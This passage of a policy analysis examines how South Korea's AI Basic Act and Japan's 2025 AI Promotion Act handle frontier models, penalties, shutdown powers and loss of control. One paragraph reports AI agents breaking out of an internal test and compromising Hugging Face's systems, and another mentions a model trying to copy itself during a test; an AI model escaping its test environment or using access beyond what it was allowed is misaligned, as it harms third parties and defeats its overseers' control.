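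### A developer that ignores a known danger

Suppose a developer trains a model above the threshold, and its testers find that the model can write working attacks on power station control software. A fix would delay the launch by a month, so the developer releases the model without one.

The company has now broken Article 32(1), since it identified and assessed a risk but did not mitigate it. It also has to report to the minister, and an honest report would reveal the violation. Omitting the finding would also break the reporting duty, but the ministry has no independent test result to compare with the report. The case would more likely start with an employee, a customer or an outside researcher who found the same flaw.

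Article 40 allows, but does not require, the minister to investigate when the ministry learns of or suspects a breach, or when someone reports one. Companies lobbied against the power. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and said the government was ready to soften the clause by decree. By January 2026, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, the government planned to investigate only in exceptional cases involving death, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Under that policy, the ministry might not investigate the power-station flaw until somebody had exploited it.

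If the ministry investigates and finds a breach, Article 40(3) lets the minister order the company to suspend or correct it. The company can then comply by adding the fix or withdrawing the model, and pay nothing. The ministry can impose an administrative fine only if the company ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which Park puts at about 20,000 US dollars. That is less than 40 cents for each of the roughly 53,000 chips in the earlier example of a week-long training run.

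Article 43 does provide for immediate fines, but not for this. DLA Piper lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order under Article 40. Set beside the firm's list of breaches that can open an investigation, the scheme looks like this:

| Breach | Can open an Article 40 investigation | When the ministry can fine |
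|---|---|---|
| No advance notice of high-impact or generative AI (Article 31(1)) | Not listed | Directly |
| No label on generated content or deepfakes (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Yes | After an ignored order |
| Failure to mitigate risks or set up the accident system (Article 32(1)) | Yes | After an ignored order |
| Failure to report results to the minister (Article 32(2)) | Yes | After an ignored order |
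| Failure to carry out the high-impact duties (Article 34(1)) | Yes | After an ignored order |
| No domestic representative, for a foreign company that needs one (Article 36) | Not listed | Directly |

A foreign developer that forgets to appoint a representative therefore risks a fine sooner than one that knowingly releases a dangerous model. This is partly reasonable, because an official can easily check whether a company has appointed someone, whereas "mitigate" needs interpretation, and it would be harsh to fine a company for misreading a duty before anyone had told it what the duty required. That reasoning does not apply to the power-station case, where the company knew exactly what was wrong. The maximum fine is also the same for every breach, regardless of the company's size or the harm caused.

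### What the Act leaves out

No article requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model. The closest thing to a pre-launch check is the confirmation of high-impact status under Article 33, which companies can choose whether to request. The Article 32 report doesn't delay a release either, since the company only has to submit its results.

The Act has no list of prohibited AI. Shin & Kim and DLA Piper both contrast this with the EU law. Kwon Chil-seung's proposal to ban certain types by decree was dropped when the bills were merged, and the Act provides no way to declare a type of system too dangerous for anyone to build. Other statutes still apply, so using a model to break into a computer remains illegal.

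Outside testing is voluntary, and the company that wants to sell a model also assesses it. In the English titles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), Article 30 is about "support for verification and certification" of safety and trustworthiness. Article 12 gives a legal basis to an AI safety institute, but Article 32 does not require developers to have their models tested there.

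The Act also specifies no catastrophic harms. It mentions nuclear facilities only as a field in which a company might use AI, alongside drinking water and student assessment. Article 32 requires developers to look for risks but does not list any, so it does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. A company could submit a careful report on biased answers and wrong medical advice without testing whether its model helps with weapons. Of the four omissions, this is the only one that the ministry could largely fix without new legislation, through the minister's notice on methods.

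NYCU's commentary likens the range of systems Article 32 covers to that of SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. The South Korean committee could have taken an emergency-stop clause from Jo In-cheol's bill, but neither Article 32 nor Article 34 contains one.

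### Whether the Act can stop a dangerous system

Article 40(3) may allow the ministry to stop a dangerous AI system, even though the Act contains no shutdown duty and caps fines at 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). If a developer is offering a model without having mitigated a known risk, an order to suspend the breach could reasonably mean an order to stop offering the model until the company has fixed it. Defying the ministry could also cost a South Korean developer government computing capacity, research money or public contracts worth much more than the fine, though a foreign company with few interests in the country has less to lose.

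But the minister's power depends on a breach of the law, and a system can be dangerous even when its developer has complied. Suppose a developer tests carefully, reduces every risk it finds and reports the results, and then outsiders discover that the model can cause severe harm in a way nobody had thought to test for. The developer has arguably met every requirement of Article 32 up to that point. The minister could say that the life-cycle duty now requires the developer to deal with the new risk, and could order a correction if it refused. But the Act does not give the minister the power to halt the model on the day of the discovery, before the developer has refused.

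An order also works only if the company still controls the system, so it would not work on a model whose weights the developer has already published.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including South Korean ones, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. He also points to an older South Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A minister who needed to stop a service quickly might therefore turn to that statute before the AI Basic Act.

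A power like Article 40 would have been hard to use in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Perez, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the South Korean Act, officials would first have had to show that a test inside a foreign company affected the South Korean market or users. They would also have needed to know whom to order to stop, but Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

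## Japan's choice between a law on advanced models and a promotion law, 2023 to February 2025

Japan's bill came from the Cabinet, so the early debate over powerful models took place in a governing-party project team and in expert groups under the Cabinet Office. In February 2024, members of the party team proposed binding duties for developers of the largest models. On 28 February 2025, the Cabinet approved a bill without those duties.

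### The Hiroshima Process and voluntary guidelines

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. After the Hiroshima summit that May, the member governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on common rules for generative AI. The talks produced guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and the G7 leaders approved both in December. Under the code, developers are supposed to identify and deal with risks while they build a system and both before and after they release it. Article 32 of the South Korean Act has close to the same requirement, but the code is voluntary. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024).

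At home, two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 for every company that develops, provides or uses AI. Their extra guidance on advanced systems came from the Hiroshima documents. The AI Strategy Team, a group of government officials, explained the preference for guidelines in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on how Japan might approach AI rules. The officials wrote that Japan hoped AI would make up for its shrinking workforce, that statutes tended to lag behind the technology, and that detailed rules of conduct could obstruct innovation. But they also noted growing doubts among some people, who thought that voluntary discipline would not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might need regulation. The government had been looking into the question since November 2023.

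### The party draft of February 2024

The most developed proposal for binding rules came from inside the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which led the government. Its AI project team, under the lawmaker Taira Masaaki, had been working on AI policy since January 2023. Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), four practising lawyers and a law professor from the team's working group, outlined a "Basic Act for Promoting Responsible AI" in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. The proposal was a set of slides with no statutory text. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, a law firm's institute, called it a private proposal in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), so it was not yet party policy.

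Under the draft, the government would designate companies that develop AI foundation models of a certain "scale and purpose". According to Atsumi & Sakai, the drafters did not intend to include small models or start-ups. Tonomura and colleagues did not specify how to measure scale and purpose. They gave as examples the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, and whether the model was general-purpose.

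The drafters did not name training compute, although the two measures of size largely determine it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU threshold. The drafters could have switched to a compute threshold without changing much else.

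A designated developer would have had to set up systems to:

- test safety in especially high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights;
- let third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- notify users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
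- promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

The list comes from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government. Tonomura and colleagues left out only the eighth, a promise to build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The commitments give biological and cyber risks as examples of what the tests should cover. The statute would have described the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards. Japan already used a version of this approach, called co-regulation, for large online platforms. It has a weakness here, because the companies with the most to lose from a strict testing standard would have helped write it.

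Developers would have regularly reported their compliance to the government or an outside body such as Japan's new AI safety institute. The government would have reviewed the reports, published its findings and, in some cases, told a developer to correct its conduct. After a breach or an incident, officials could have demanded more information and inspected the developer's premises.

The draft also provided for monetary and criminal penalties but left the amounts for later. It was unclear what would trigger them. On one slide the penalties apply to breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, while on the summary slide they apply to breaches of duties and orders generally. Under the narrower version, a company that skipped its safety tests but admitted this in its report would have faced no penalty unless it later disobeyed an order.

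On paper, the draft went further than the South Korean Act in several respects. Article 32 of that Act does not require outside testing or specifically mention the protection of model weights. However, Article 32 does require developers to fix dangers found in testing, and none of the seven Japanese duties clearly did so. Japanese officials would have had to rely on their power to demand a correction.

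### The argument for binding duties

Tonomura and colleagues argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding law, and described two things that could go wrong if Japan alone did not. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process uses its own frontier model to offer a service in Japan. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it can't assess the risk.

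The other scenario concerns a large American company that follows the Hiroshima code and normally gives Japan some information. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with the American and European regulators that have legal powers over it. Japan gets less information, and gets it later, while the damage spreads.

Both scenarios are about information and don't depend on AI timelines or on a model escaping human control, so a minister who thought those risks remote could still accept the argument. The scenario with the American company is more convincing, because large American developers have offices and customers in Japan and would probably obey a legal duty there. A company in an uncooperative country could ignore a Japanese designation as easily as the Hiroshima code, unless Japan was prepared to block its service, and the draft did not specify how Japan would do that.

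For a few months, a binding law looked likely. Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* cited a Nikkei report that the LDP would ask for a law within the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. BSA (2024), the software trade body, supported the draft's objectives in April. The same day, the project team's white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), proposed relying mainly on voluntary action, supported by guidelines and "the minimum necessary" binding law. Its slogan was to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. On 1 May, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says* (Allan, 2024) cited another Nikkei report that the government was considering rules for large developers, possibly with fines, and aimed to submit a bill in 2025.

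Officials took the option seriously. In a May 2024 paper, the Strategy Team proposed examining whether a law was needed to supplement the guidelines for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, such as large foundation models. Its reasons included security risks and the difficulty of dealing with a problem in a widely used model once many other companies have built on it. Like the party's drafters, the team favoured co-regulation, in which a statute would set the basic duties and government and industry would work out the details together in a specialist body such as the AI safety institute.

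The officials also argued against regulation, saying that rules would cost companies money and might make them too cautious, and that the government would struggle to enforce them against developers abroad. They warned that companies might gain influence over regulators, because outsiders cannot see inside AI systems. They knew about the foreign compute thresholds, including an American one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, and cited a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. But they doubted that a model's size would remain a good guide to its abilities, and suggested considering its uses as well. They made these points six months before South Korea's science committee merged its bills, so Japan already knew about compute thresholds when it decided not to use one.

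### The AI Institutional Study Group

The government set up the AI Institutional Study Group in July 2024 to consider what rules Japan needed, including whether it needed an AI law at all. The group worked under the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts. Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The Study Group had 14 members, among them lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser and people from Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT. Its deputy chair, Murakami Akiko, headed the AI safety institute. Three of the five people who wrote the party draft also took part, Tonomura and Ikegai in the Study Group and Okada on the Strategy Council. The discussions therefore included people who knew the case for binding duties in detail, but the experts settled on something weaker.

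The Study Group heard 15 witnesses over three days in August and September. Google, Microsoft and Meta appeared on the last day, along with NTT, a bank and an academic. The earlier witnesses included the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, the city of Kobe, a parcel delivery company and a committee on international standards. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the witnesses. Most of those who appeared used AI or built products with it, so the hearings were more useful for learning how a rule would affect ordinary businesses than for learning what the most capable models might soon be able to do.

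The group did not meet again until 26 December, the day South Korea's Assembly passed its Act. It spent an hour that morning on a draft summary, according to the minutes, *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). It then joined the Strategy Council for a half-hour meeting at the Prime Minister's office. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru told the government there to submit a bill soon.

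In December the Cabinet Office prepared an outline of the bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's drafts. The outline described a law to promote AI research and use, with a basic plan and a strategy headquarters. Public consultation on the summary ran until 23 January, so the public was commenting on the reasoning for a law whose general form officials had already chosen.

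### Why the Study Group preferred existing laws

The Strategy Council and the Study Group approved the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. Their main argument was that existing laws already dealt with many harms from AI. They cited two cases that fell under the criminal code, one in which a person had used generative AI to write a computer virus and another in which a person had used it to create a female character and cheat people out of money. These cases show that existing law can apply to users who commit crimes, but they are little evidence that it covers a developer that releases a model without testing whether it helps people write viruses.

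The experts acknowledged that penalties make rules more effective, but objected that a rule with penalties has to be precise, takes time to define, and might hold back the industry. Guidelines can change faster, although they depend on companies' cooperation. The experts concluded that the law should regulate only problems that the government can't expect companies to deal with voluntarily. They also thought that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them too hesitant about research and new services.

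That last point is weak for frontier AI because foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, as the interim summary acknowledges elsewhere. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, made the same objection in the consultation and said that the character of domestic companies should not be the starting point.

On thresholds, the experts wrote only that other countries used training compute or user numbers, that developers were now building capable models that did not depend on scale, and that Japan needed to consider which factors to use. This is a fair criticism of a fixed compute threshold but a much weaker objection to the party draft, which had left the measure open and could have included capability test results.

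### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The summary's introduction mentions that people might use AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. The recommendations leave these risks to the national security ministries, which were to consider further measures. The experts did not suggest any duty for the companies whose models might help people do these things.

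The experts treated accidents involving medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services as matters for the existing regulator in each industry. They said the government should consider revising the existing rules or creating new ones if a new risk appeared that those rules could not handle. They also used the term "systemic risk" differently from the EU, to mean a failure that spreads from one system to others. They imagined a future in which society relies on many connected AI systems that start behaving unexpectedly.

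A table in the summary matches examples of AI risks with the laws that apply to them. One row covers the fear that people will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human, and its entry under applicable laws is "none". The December draft also had "none" for harmful interaction between people and AI. A member of the public suggested adding the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures to that row, and in the final version loss of control is the only risk in the table without a law.

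According to the secretariat's record of the comments, JEITA told the government that any new law should concentrate on risks that no existing law covered. The industry body otherwise wanted light rules, and its argument followed from the Study Group's principle of starting with existing laws. The secretariat gave its standard reply that the comment would be a reference for future policy.

The experts said the government should first find out how companies develop and use AI, and then consider whether serious dangers call for rules. Investigating first makes sense for biased hiring software, because early cases do limited damage and show officials what to fix. With a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the first case might be a catastrophe, so useful evidence would have to come from tests before release. The summary encourages such tests but leaves them to developers.

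### The public consultation

The consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations. Many individuals wanted a law with penalties, mostly because of copyright and deepfakes. Only 55 comments, about 1%, concerned the section on threats to life, systemic risk and national security.

Companies mostly wanted narrow investigations, clear definitions and rules that matched those abroad. Google and Microsoft welcomed the reliance on existing laws and guidelines. SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms group, worried that some foreign companies might weigh the penalties against the profits and operate in grey areas, and asked for the same rules for domestic and foreign companies. Opinion on compute was divided. The AI Governance Association agreed that size was a poor guide to performance, while JEITA thought that Japan should coordinate with other countries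 on measures such as training compute. Meta said that Japan should justify any criterion that other countries did not use, though it did not defend compute itself.

The demand for penalties led to small changes. The secretariat added examples of what a government guideline might cover, such as ways to reduce inappropriate output. It also added the criminal cases that showed how existing law applied. On 4 February it told the members that none of the revisions changed the substance.

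At that half-hour meeting, one member, unnamed in the minutes, made the most direct case for stronger rules. The member said that innovation and regulation do not necessarily conflict, and that where they do, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term (*AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025). Others warned that one serious accident could turn the public against AI. Nobody objected when Matsuo asked for approval. Taira, who had led the party's project team and was now digital minister, said the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country would not change.

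### From the party draft to the Cabinet bill

The Study Group did not mention the party draft in its account of earlier Japanese work on AI rules, so it never answered the draft point by point. The table below compares the draft with the bill, using the Cabinet Office's outline of the law, and gives the reasons from the interim summary that are relevant to each change.

| Party draft, February 2024 | Cabinet bill, February 2025 | Reason given |
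|---|---|---|
| Support for research, skills and AI use | Kept and expanded, with a basic plan and a headquarters of all ministers | Japan lags in developing and using AI, and policy needs central direction |
| Designation of large-model developers | Dropped | Size may not match ability, and the right criteria need more study |
| Seven duties for those developers | Replaced by government guidelines based on international norms | Companies should act voluntarily where possible |
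| Regular compliance reports | Replaced by government information-gathering, with a general duty on businesses to cooperate | Officials need companies' help, but disclosure should not be excessive |
| Correction demands and inspections | Replaced by investigation, guidance and advice | No separate reason for leaving out inspections; officials should not use their powers arbitrarily |
| Monetary and criminal penalties | Dropped | Penalties may hold back the industry, and precise rules take time to write |

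Of the party drafters' concerns, the Study Group kept the one about information most fully. It decided that officials could not investigate serious incidents without companies' help, so a law should let them ask domestic and foreign companies for it. This addresses the problem behind both of the drafters' scenarios, but with a much weaker tool. After an accident, an American developer would have to choose whether to answer first to a European regulator that can fine it or a Japanese ministry that can only request help. The drafters had predicted that Japan would come second, and the bill gave the company no stronger legal reason to put Japan first.

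The change of government in Washington does not easily explain why the binding duties disappeared. The December draft, officially translated as the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report (Tentative)*, already contained the preference for voluntary action and the doubts about compute. Ichikawa (2025), writing for the American think tank CSIS, places the Japanese bill in a worldwide shift towards innovation that began with President Trump's second term and the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but the draft came before both. Trump had won the election by then, and Japanese officials may have guessed what he would do, but he did not revoke the American threshold until January. That decision made it easier to defend a choice the experts had already made.

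## The Japanese Diet's debate and the Act of May 2025

The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for a new AI law, that Japan was behind in AI and that its public was worried about the technology. According to the office's overview of the bill, private AI investment in 2023 was about $700 million in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. Although the bill regulated very little, the office also supported it with a KPMG survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought existing rules were enough for people to use AI safely.

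### Passage through the two houses

The bill went first to the House of Representatives, where the governing coalition of the LDP and Komeito had lost its majority in the October 2024 election. The coalition needed opposition votes, so the opposition had a better chance than usual of changing a Cabinet bill.

Most of the opposition's known votes were in favour. The House's Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 18 April, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), an article from an English-language outlet close to the Japanese Communist Party. The two coalition parties voted for it together with the Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, and Nippon Ishin no Kai, a centre-right one. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against. The full House passed the bill on 24 April. (The government's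 copy of the committee's supplementary resolution also has the date 24 April, perhaps taken from the plenary vote.)

The coalition still had a majority in the House of Councillors, which held a plenary session on the bill on 16 May, pictured in The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). At such sessions, a minister usually introduces an important bill and answers the parties' questions before committee work begins. The House's Cabinet Committee adopted a resolution on 27 May, and the full House passed the bill the next day. The governing bloc, the Constitutional Democrats and Ishin again voted in favour and the Communists and Reiwa against, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025). The press reports name the parties on each side but give no vote totals.

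The government promulgated the law on 4 June as Act No. 53 of 2025, and most of its articles took effect that day. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of Japan.

None of these reports mentions an amendment, and the outline of the law barely changed in the Diet. *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka, 2025), by a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, describes a bill of four chapters and 28 articles, and the Act has the same number of each. The Government of Japan's explanatory paper, which officials gave the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in January, lists the subjects of the first ten articles in the same order as the Act. The Diet could still have reworded sentences without changing this outline, but the parties that voted with the government seem to have put their requests into the resolutions rather than the law.

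### Weapons and loss of control in committee

This account of the debate is based on two short articles in Japan Press Weekly and the resolutions of the two Cabinet Committees. It does not draw on the committees' minutes, which would be the best source. Both articles cover only the Communist members' questions. Neither mentions an expert witness or any exchange about the most capable models, loss of control or the lack of penalties, so it is unclear what the other parties asked about these subjects.

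In the House of Representatives committee, Shiokawa Tetsuya of the Communist Party objected to the bill's description of AI as important for security. He connected it with a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States on AI research for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. He pointed out that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had already presented a concept for unmanned aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Kegoya Masanori, a defence ministry official, replied that the ministry had not yet determined what the unmanned aircraft would be able to do.

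Shiokawa then demanded a ban on AI in deadly weapons. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for science and technology policy, answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. His answer did not exclude weapons under partial human control. Shiokawa replied that the distinction between fully and semi-autonomous weapons was irrelevant and that the government should rule out military use altogether.

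Inoue Satoshi returned to the subject in the House of Councillors committee on 27 May. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025), he wanted the bill itself to prohibit military use, though the article does not mention a formal amendment. He quoted the head of the Ground Self-Defense Force, who expected AI and unmanned technology to change combat dramatically, and asked whether the ministry would let the force become more lethal. Kegoya replied that greater lethality would be one factor in reducing Japan's own casualties.

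These exchanges were about weapons that a government builds on purpose. The worry about frontier AI is more often that a commercial model will help a private person build one, and a ban on military AI would do nothing about that. The Communists also read a lot into the bill. Japan Press Weekly describes the Act as a law that may lead to highly lethal AI weapons, but its only reference to national security gives a reason for keeping AI research in Japan and authorises no weapon. (South Korea's Act exempts defence AI. Japan's has no such exemption, and hardly needs one when there are so few duties to be exempt from.)

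The Communists' recorded objection was that the bill might help the military. Japan Press Weekly does not give Reiwa's reasons. No party is known to have voted against the bill because it lacked duties for frontier developers.

Mentions of loss of control are even harder to find. The Government of Japan's copy of Kiuchi's science policy slides from July 2025, two months after the vote, lists more sophisticated crime and cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, disinformation, copyright infringement, and effects on jobs and education as risks of AI, but does not include loss of control. But that September, at the first meeting of the new Headquarters, the internal affairs minister noted warnings that people might become unable to control AI, according to the Government of Japan's record.

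### The supplementary resolutions

The House of Representatives committee attached 15 requests to the bill, according to the text published by the Government of Japan, and the House of Councillors committee attached 20. The two resolutions share much of their wording. Neither resolution treats advanced models as a separate class or mentions weapons, cyberattacks, training compute or loss of control. Some of the requests could still affect a frontier developer.

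| Subject | House of Representatives, April | House of Councillors, May |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Promote research on making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims (clause 1) | Same (clause 1) |
| Companies that ignore guidance | Consider effective measures where serious risks may arise, and act on the results (clause 9) | Consider effective measures for these companies and for overseas ones, and strengthen international cooperation (clause 14) |
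| Incidents | No equivalent | Gather information quickly, share it in normal times too, and detect accidents or likely accidents early (clause 14) |
| Safety work | No equivalent | Promote technology that reduces risks such as discrimination and false information, and encourage companies to prevent inappropriate output (clause 12) |
| New risks | If existing laws and guidelines cannot cope, consider regulation matched to the degree of risk (clause 14) | Same (clause 19) |

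The alignment clause comes closest to the frontier AI safety debate. Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and people who worry about loss of control usually regard alignment as the central technical problem. Both committees put it in their first clause, next to the principle that AI must not harm human dignity. They asked only for research and did not suggest requiring developers to show that a model is aligned before releasing it.

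The committees evidently saw the lack of penalties as a gap, since a law that relies on guidance needs some way to deal with companies that ignore it. The House of Representatives committee told the government to find one for matters that might create serious risks. The House of Councillors committee removed the restriction to serious risks and added overseas companies, which was sensible because both resolutions acknowledge that most generative AI services in Japan come from abroad.

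Both committees also asked officials to protect trade secrets and not to demand excessive disclosure. To judge whether a model was dangerous, an official would need its test results and some account of its safeguards, which companies tend to keep confidential. The government could cite this request to justify a gentle inquiry, or the other to justify a demanding one.

Only the clause on new risks explicitly raises the possibility of regulation. It applies once a new risk has "materialised", so the protection it offers depends on how that word is interpreted. The Japanese term, *kenzaika*, means that something latent has come into the open. A laboratory test in which a model planned and carried out an attack on a copy of a power company's network could meet that definition before anyone was hurt, but a cautious ministry could read the term as requiring a real attack.

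Counting clauses gives a rough idea of what the committees agreed on. About a third of the clauses in each resolution are mainly about promoting AI, through support for Japanese language models, start-ups, skilled workers and public-sector use. Each resolution has one clause on deepfake pornography and one on intellectual property. In the Government of Japan's copy of the House of Councillors resolution, one clause covers jobs and another warns against using AI as an easy excuse to cut staff. A further clause covers data centres, including matters that affect their neighbours, such as sunlight and waste heat.

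However, the resolutions don't show what share of the debate went to catastrophic risk, as against deepfakes, copyright and jobs. Both omit the Communists' questions about weapons, presumably because the parties that supported the bill didn't share the concern. Questions about dangerous models could have been left out for the same reason. Cyberattacks may be missing because members thought the subject belonged under a separate bill on active cyber defence. Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense bill allows collection and use of private information without consent* (2025) reports that the House of Representatives committee had that bill before it in March.

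### Principles and the duty to cooperate

The Act applies to "artificial intelligence-related technology", which Article 2 defines as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the systems that use it. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models. The Act defines no narrower class of systems, so any special treatment for the most capable models has to come from later government decisions.

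Article 3 contains the principles. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), they are to:

- follow the principles of the older basic acts on science and on the digital society;
- keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make the industry more competitive;
- support AI at every stage from basic research to everyday use;
- ensure that people develop and use AI appropriately, through transparency and other necessary measures;
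- promote international cooperation, with Japan in a leading role.

Only the fourth principle deals with risk. It gives crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of what may result from developing or using AI "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods". Using AI for a cyberattack clearly fits this wording. Loss of control fits less well, because a developer could have a proper purpose, follow accepted methods and still produce a model that acts against the developer's wishes. A lawyer could answer that releasing such a model without enough testing was an inappropriate method. Japanese Law Translation's outline of the Act shortens the principle to ensuring transparency for appropriate research and use.

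Article 7 sets out the duty on companies, which covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in business. They are to try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Research institutions and citizens only have to endeavour to cooperate. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the business duty as one of reasonable efforts, which is milder than the official translation. In practice the difference is small, because the Act has no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate.

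A laboratory that trains a model and publishes the weights without selling anything might claim to be a research institution under Article 6, with the weaker duty. That claim would probably fail for a company that also runs a commercial chatbot. The Act has no counterpart to the South Korean provision on conduct abroad, so it is unclear what, if anything, a foreign developer with no business in Japan owes the government.

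### Guidelines, inquiries and the Basic Plan

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms so that people develop and use AI appropriately. The minister's July slides give the Hiroshima AI Process as the basis for these guidelines. The Act reaches frontier AI through this article, because the Hiroshima code of conduct is aimed at developers of advanced systems. In a guideline, the government can ask more of these developers than of a shop with a customer-service chatbot, and it can revise the guideline without going back to the Diet.

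The legal weight of a guideline is less clear. Article 7 obliges companies to cooperate with government measures, and a guideline is arguably one of them. If so, a developer that ignored a guideline on testing would breach the Act. But the breach would have no consequences, so no company has much reason to argue the point in court.

Article 16 provides for government inquiries. The government is to:

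- collect information on trends in AI research and use, in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests;
- consider countermeasures on the basis of that analysis;
- carry out other research that helps to promote AI;
- give guidance, advice and information to research institutions, companies and others, or take other necessary measures.

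The first of these tasks does not require any harm to have occurred. Officials could therefore ask a developer about a model before it went on sale, which makes the article more useful for frontier AI than a power that applies only after someone has been harmed. The case analysis requires an infringement, so officials would have to treat a near miss, such as a model that tried and failed to copy itself during a test, as information on trends.

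None of these tasks comes with a power to demand documents, enter premises or compel a company to answer questions. The phrase "other necessary measures" would not support a fine or a recall, because Japanese officials need a specific legal basis to impose a duty or take away a right. Guidance is also voluntary under general Japanese law, and the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat someone badly for declining to follow guidance.

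Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan that sets out its policy and the measures it will take. The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the plan, the Prime Minister submits it to the Cabinet for a decision, and the government must then publish it without delay. The plan commits ministries but not companies, so it could fund a national programme to test frontier models, for example, but could not require a developer to submit one. The Act sets no date for the first plan and does not require it to cover safety.

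The Prime Minister chairs the Headquarters, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and every other minister as a member. This gives AI policy high political rank, but the Headquarters is a coordinating body with no inspectors of its own, and the Cabinet Office does its administrative work. Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else for cooperation, which would include AI developers.

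The government must also review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social change, and take any measures it finds necessary. This review could lead to stricter rules, but like the plan, it has no deadline.

### A model that helps cyberattackers

An American company offers a new chatbot to customers in Japan. A security researcher warns the company that the model writes working ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), and the company does nothing. A month later, criminals use the model to break into a firm that supplies hospitals, and its deliveries stop.

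Kishi Makiko, an opposition member of the House of Councillors, told a committee in November 2025 that ransomware attacks on large companies such as the mail-order firm Askul had disrupted purchases of medical and nursing-care equipment. No one in that exchange linked the attacks to AI.

If the researcher also warned the government, officials could act before the attack by treating the warning as information on trends. Afterwards they would have a case to analyse as well, since the criminals used AI for a wrongful purpose and harmed other people's interests. Their options under the Act would be these:

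| Government action | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ask the developer for its test results and records of misuse | Allowed under Article 16, and the Headquarters may ask under Article 25; the developer must cooperate, but pays no penalty if it refuses |
| Advise the developer to block certain requests, check who its users are, or withdraw the model | Allowed under Article 16, as voluntary guidance |
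| Warn hospitals and other possible victims | Allowed under Article 16, as information |
| Publish an analysis that names the developer | No express power and no express ban |
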